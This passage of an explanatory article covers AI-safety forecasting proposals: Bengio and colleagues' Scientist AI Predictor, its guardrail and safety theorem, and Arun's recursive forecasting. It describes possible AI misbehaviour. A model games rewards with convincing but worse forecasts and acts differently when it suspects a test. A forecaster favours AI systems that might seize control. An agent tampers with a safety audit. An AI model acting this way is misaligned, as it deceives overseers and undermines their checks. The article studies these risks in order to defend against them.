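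The Predictor may still learn to forecast its own effects. It has to answer questions such as "If the newspaper prints 90%, how likely is a run?" It is trained to answer these correctly, but no update reinforces making a run more or less likely. Developers may record later events and use them to train a future version, as long as they treat those events like any other data.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Training must treat a Predictor the same as its counterpart in which future events that were equally likely beforehand are swapped. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the marker from both sides to a point five steps right of zero, because its mirror image would steer the marker to a point five steps left. But it can steer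 the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

The symmetry therefore excludes only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has it. A partly trained network almost certainly would not, so they require the symmetry only of the training process. They also say the symmetry is hard to verify from a model's answers, and that they have not fully worked out how its mathematical version relates to the plain-language one.

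### Deciding what to release

The scaffold decides whether to release an answer and, if several answers would be accurate once published, which one. Its rules must be explicit and open to audit. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, and under a rule to choose the least harmful answer, the scaffold would release 10%. This choice deliberately steers the outcome, but people can read the rule and object to it.

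Heitzig proposes choosing the smallest self-consistent set at this step instead, but notes that the scaffold releases only one answer. If a run has a 70% chance without a forecast, Heitzig's rule gives "70% to 90%", whereas the harm-based rule still gives 10%. Heitzig's rule does not require judging which outcomes are bad, so it cannot avoid them.

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release, and it withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. If the chance of a run is 40% when the newspaper prints nothing and 90% when it prints a forecast of 90%, the odds rise from 2:3 to 9:1, a factor of 13.5. The comparison assumes that withholding the answer is safe, which may not be true in an emergency.

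Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how such a guardrail could supervise an AI agent. When the agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding system can then install the patch, ask a person or refuse. They still describe Scientist AI in terms of "design requirements". They would combine the Predictor with independent checks, monitoring and limits on what the agent can access.

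### What the safety theorem proves

Even with a harmless training objective, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. They prove that

Chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

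When untrained Predictors are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share among Predictors with similar loss. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because it averages over the groups. Whether C and R are small matters more, and the paper argues that they are but does not prove it. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

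The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

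But the tiny number comes almost entirely from assuming that errors are independent. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so one flaw can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that underrates slow psychological harm, for example, might misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in 100 had that flaw, the share of dangerous Predictors would be 1 in 100. The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. It requires that training include questions about harm, which should make such errors increase the loss more, but this doesn't establish how rare dangerous Predictors are.

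The argument for a small C is that no part of training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. This is plausible for the routes to a dangerous Predictor that consequence-invariant training blocks. A model that develops its own internal search is harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues expect that such a model's aims would show in its explanations or that it would make a rare pattern of errors, but they concede that a network could contain beliefs that never appear in its explanations.

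Researchers could test the claim about R by searching for dangerous Predictors among models with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none would not prove it. The paper also contains a simpler result that does not depend on the claims about C and R. If training eventually reaches the Bayesian posterior, and the posterior's own guarded answers are safe, the finished system is safe. This result does not cover a model whose training stops earlier, as it always would in practice.

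The guarantee covers only harm that arises from the Predictor itself. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of accurate forecasts, adversarial questions, agents built around the Predictor, and interactions among Predictors. It also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the result. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, so a harmful system can qualify as safe if the data don't reveal the hazard. Someone must also define the harm in advance, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and leave unresolved.

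### Recursive forecasting

Developers may need to reward a model for long-range forecasts long before the outcomes are known. In the April 2026 post *Recursive forecasting*, Arun imagines a model that gives excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. Its developers score these forecasts against what happened, but grade longer-range ones on how convincing they look. The model therefore learns to produce polished reasoning about distant events, even when it could make a better forecast.

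Arun proposes splitting a long forecast into short steps. For an election on 7 November, the developers would proceed as follows:

| Date | What the model forecasts | What its forecast is scored against |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its own answer on 7 September | The September answer |
| 7 September | Its own answer on 7 October | The October answer |
| 7 October | The election result | The result on 7 November |

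The model receives its reward for each forecast within about a month. This can reward honesty. Suppose the October forecast will be 80% if the polls go well and 40% if they go badly, and that the two are equally likely. If the September forecast is scored by its squared error against the October one, the best September answer is the average, 60%, which is also the candidate's true chance of winning as of September. The same reasoning applies to the August forecast. The last forecast must be scored against the real outcome, because otherwise the model could answer 50% every month with no error.

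The method resembles *temporal difference learning*, an established technique that trains an estimate to match a later one. But Arun's main aim is to get honest answers from a model that can already forecast well but pursues only near-term rewards. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *higher order forecasts* suggests a similar chain of forecasts for humans, who have little reason to bet on a question about 2050 but might bet on what next year's forecast will be.

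Small biases can add up along the chain. If the model gives up a little reward at each step to sound optimistic, and this adds 2 percentage points a month, a forecast made a year ahead will be 24 points too high. The bias grows linearly like this under the Brier score, but Arun notes that it grows exponentially under the log score. Training should reduce the bias, since each step reveals an error that the next update can correct. The model must also believe that the developers will score its forecasts this way. If it suspects a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good.

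Recursive forecasting uses live events, so it lacks the protection that past data provides. It is also meant for models that already seek reward, which are the ones most likely to use any influence they have. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a shared system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that most will speed up, and the forecast comes true because each company fears being left behind. The danger grows if the model can also act in the world between its forecasts. Arun mentions possible remedies, such as asking about a world without the forecaster, but says they would need changes to work with recursive forecasting.

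The final measurement can also fail to capture what developers want to know. Suppose they ask which method of detecting misbehaviour in AI models will work best, and judge the methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The forecasting model then scores best by naming the method that will catch those models, even if that method would miss real misbehaviour. If the question is whether AI systems will seize control, the forecasting model might expect those systems to hand out the final rewards, and give the answer they would prefer. Arun suggests using the training method mainly for questions that will be resolved well before any such takeover, or scoring forecasts of early warning signs, such as the failure of safety controls.

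Arun also warns against using the forecasts to train other systems. If developers reward an AI agent whenever the forecaster predicts that the agent will pass a future safety audit, the agent has an incentive to tamper with the audit. An honest forecaster that expects the tampering to succeed will then predict a pass.
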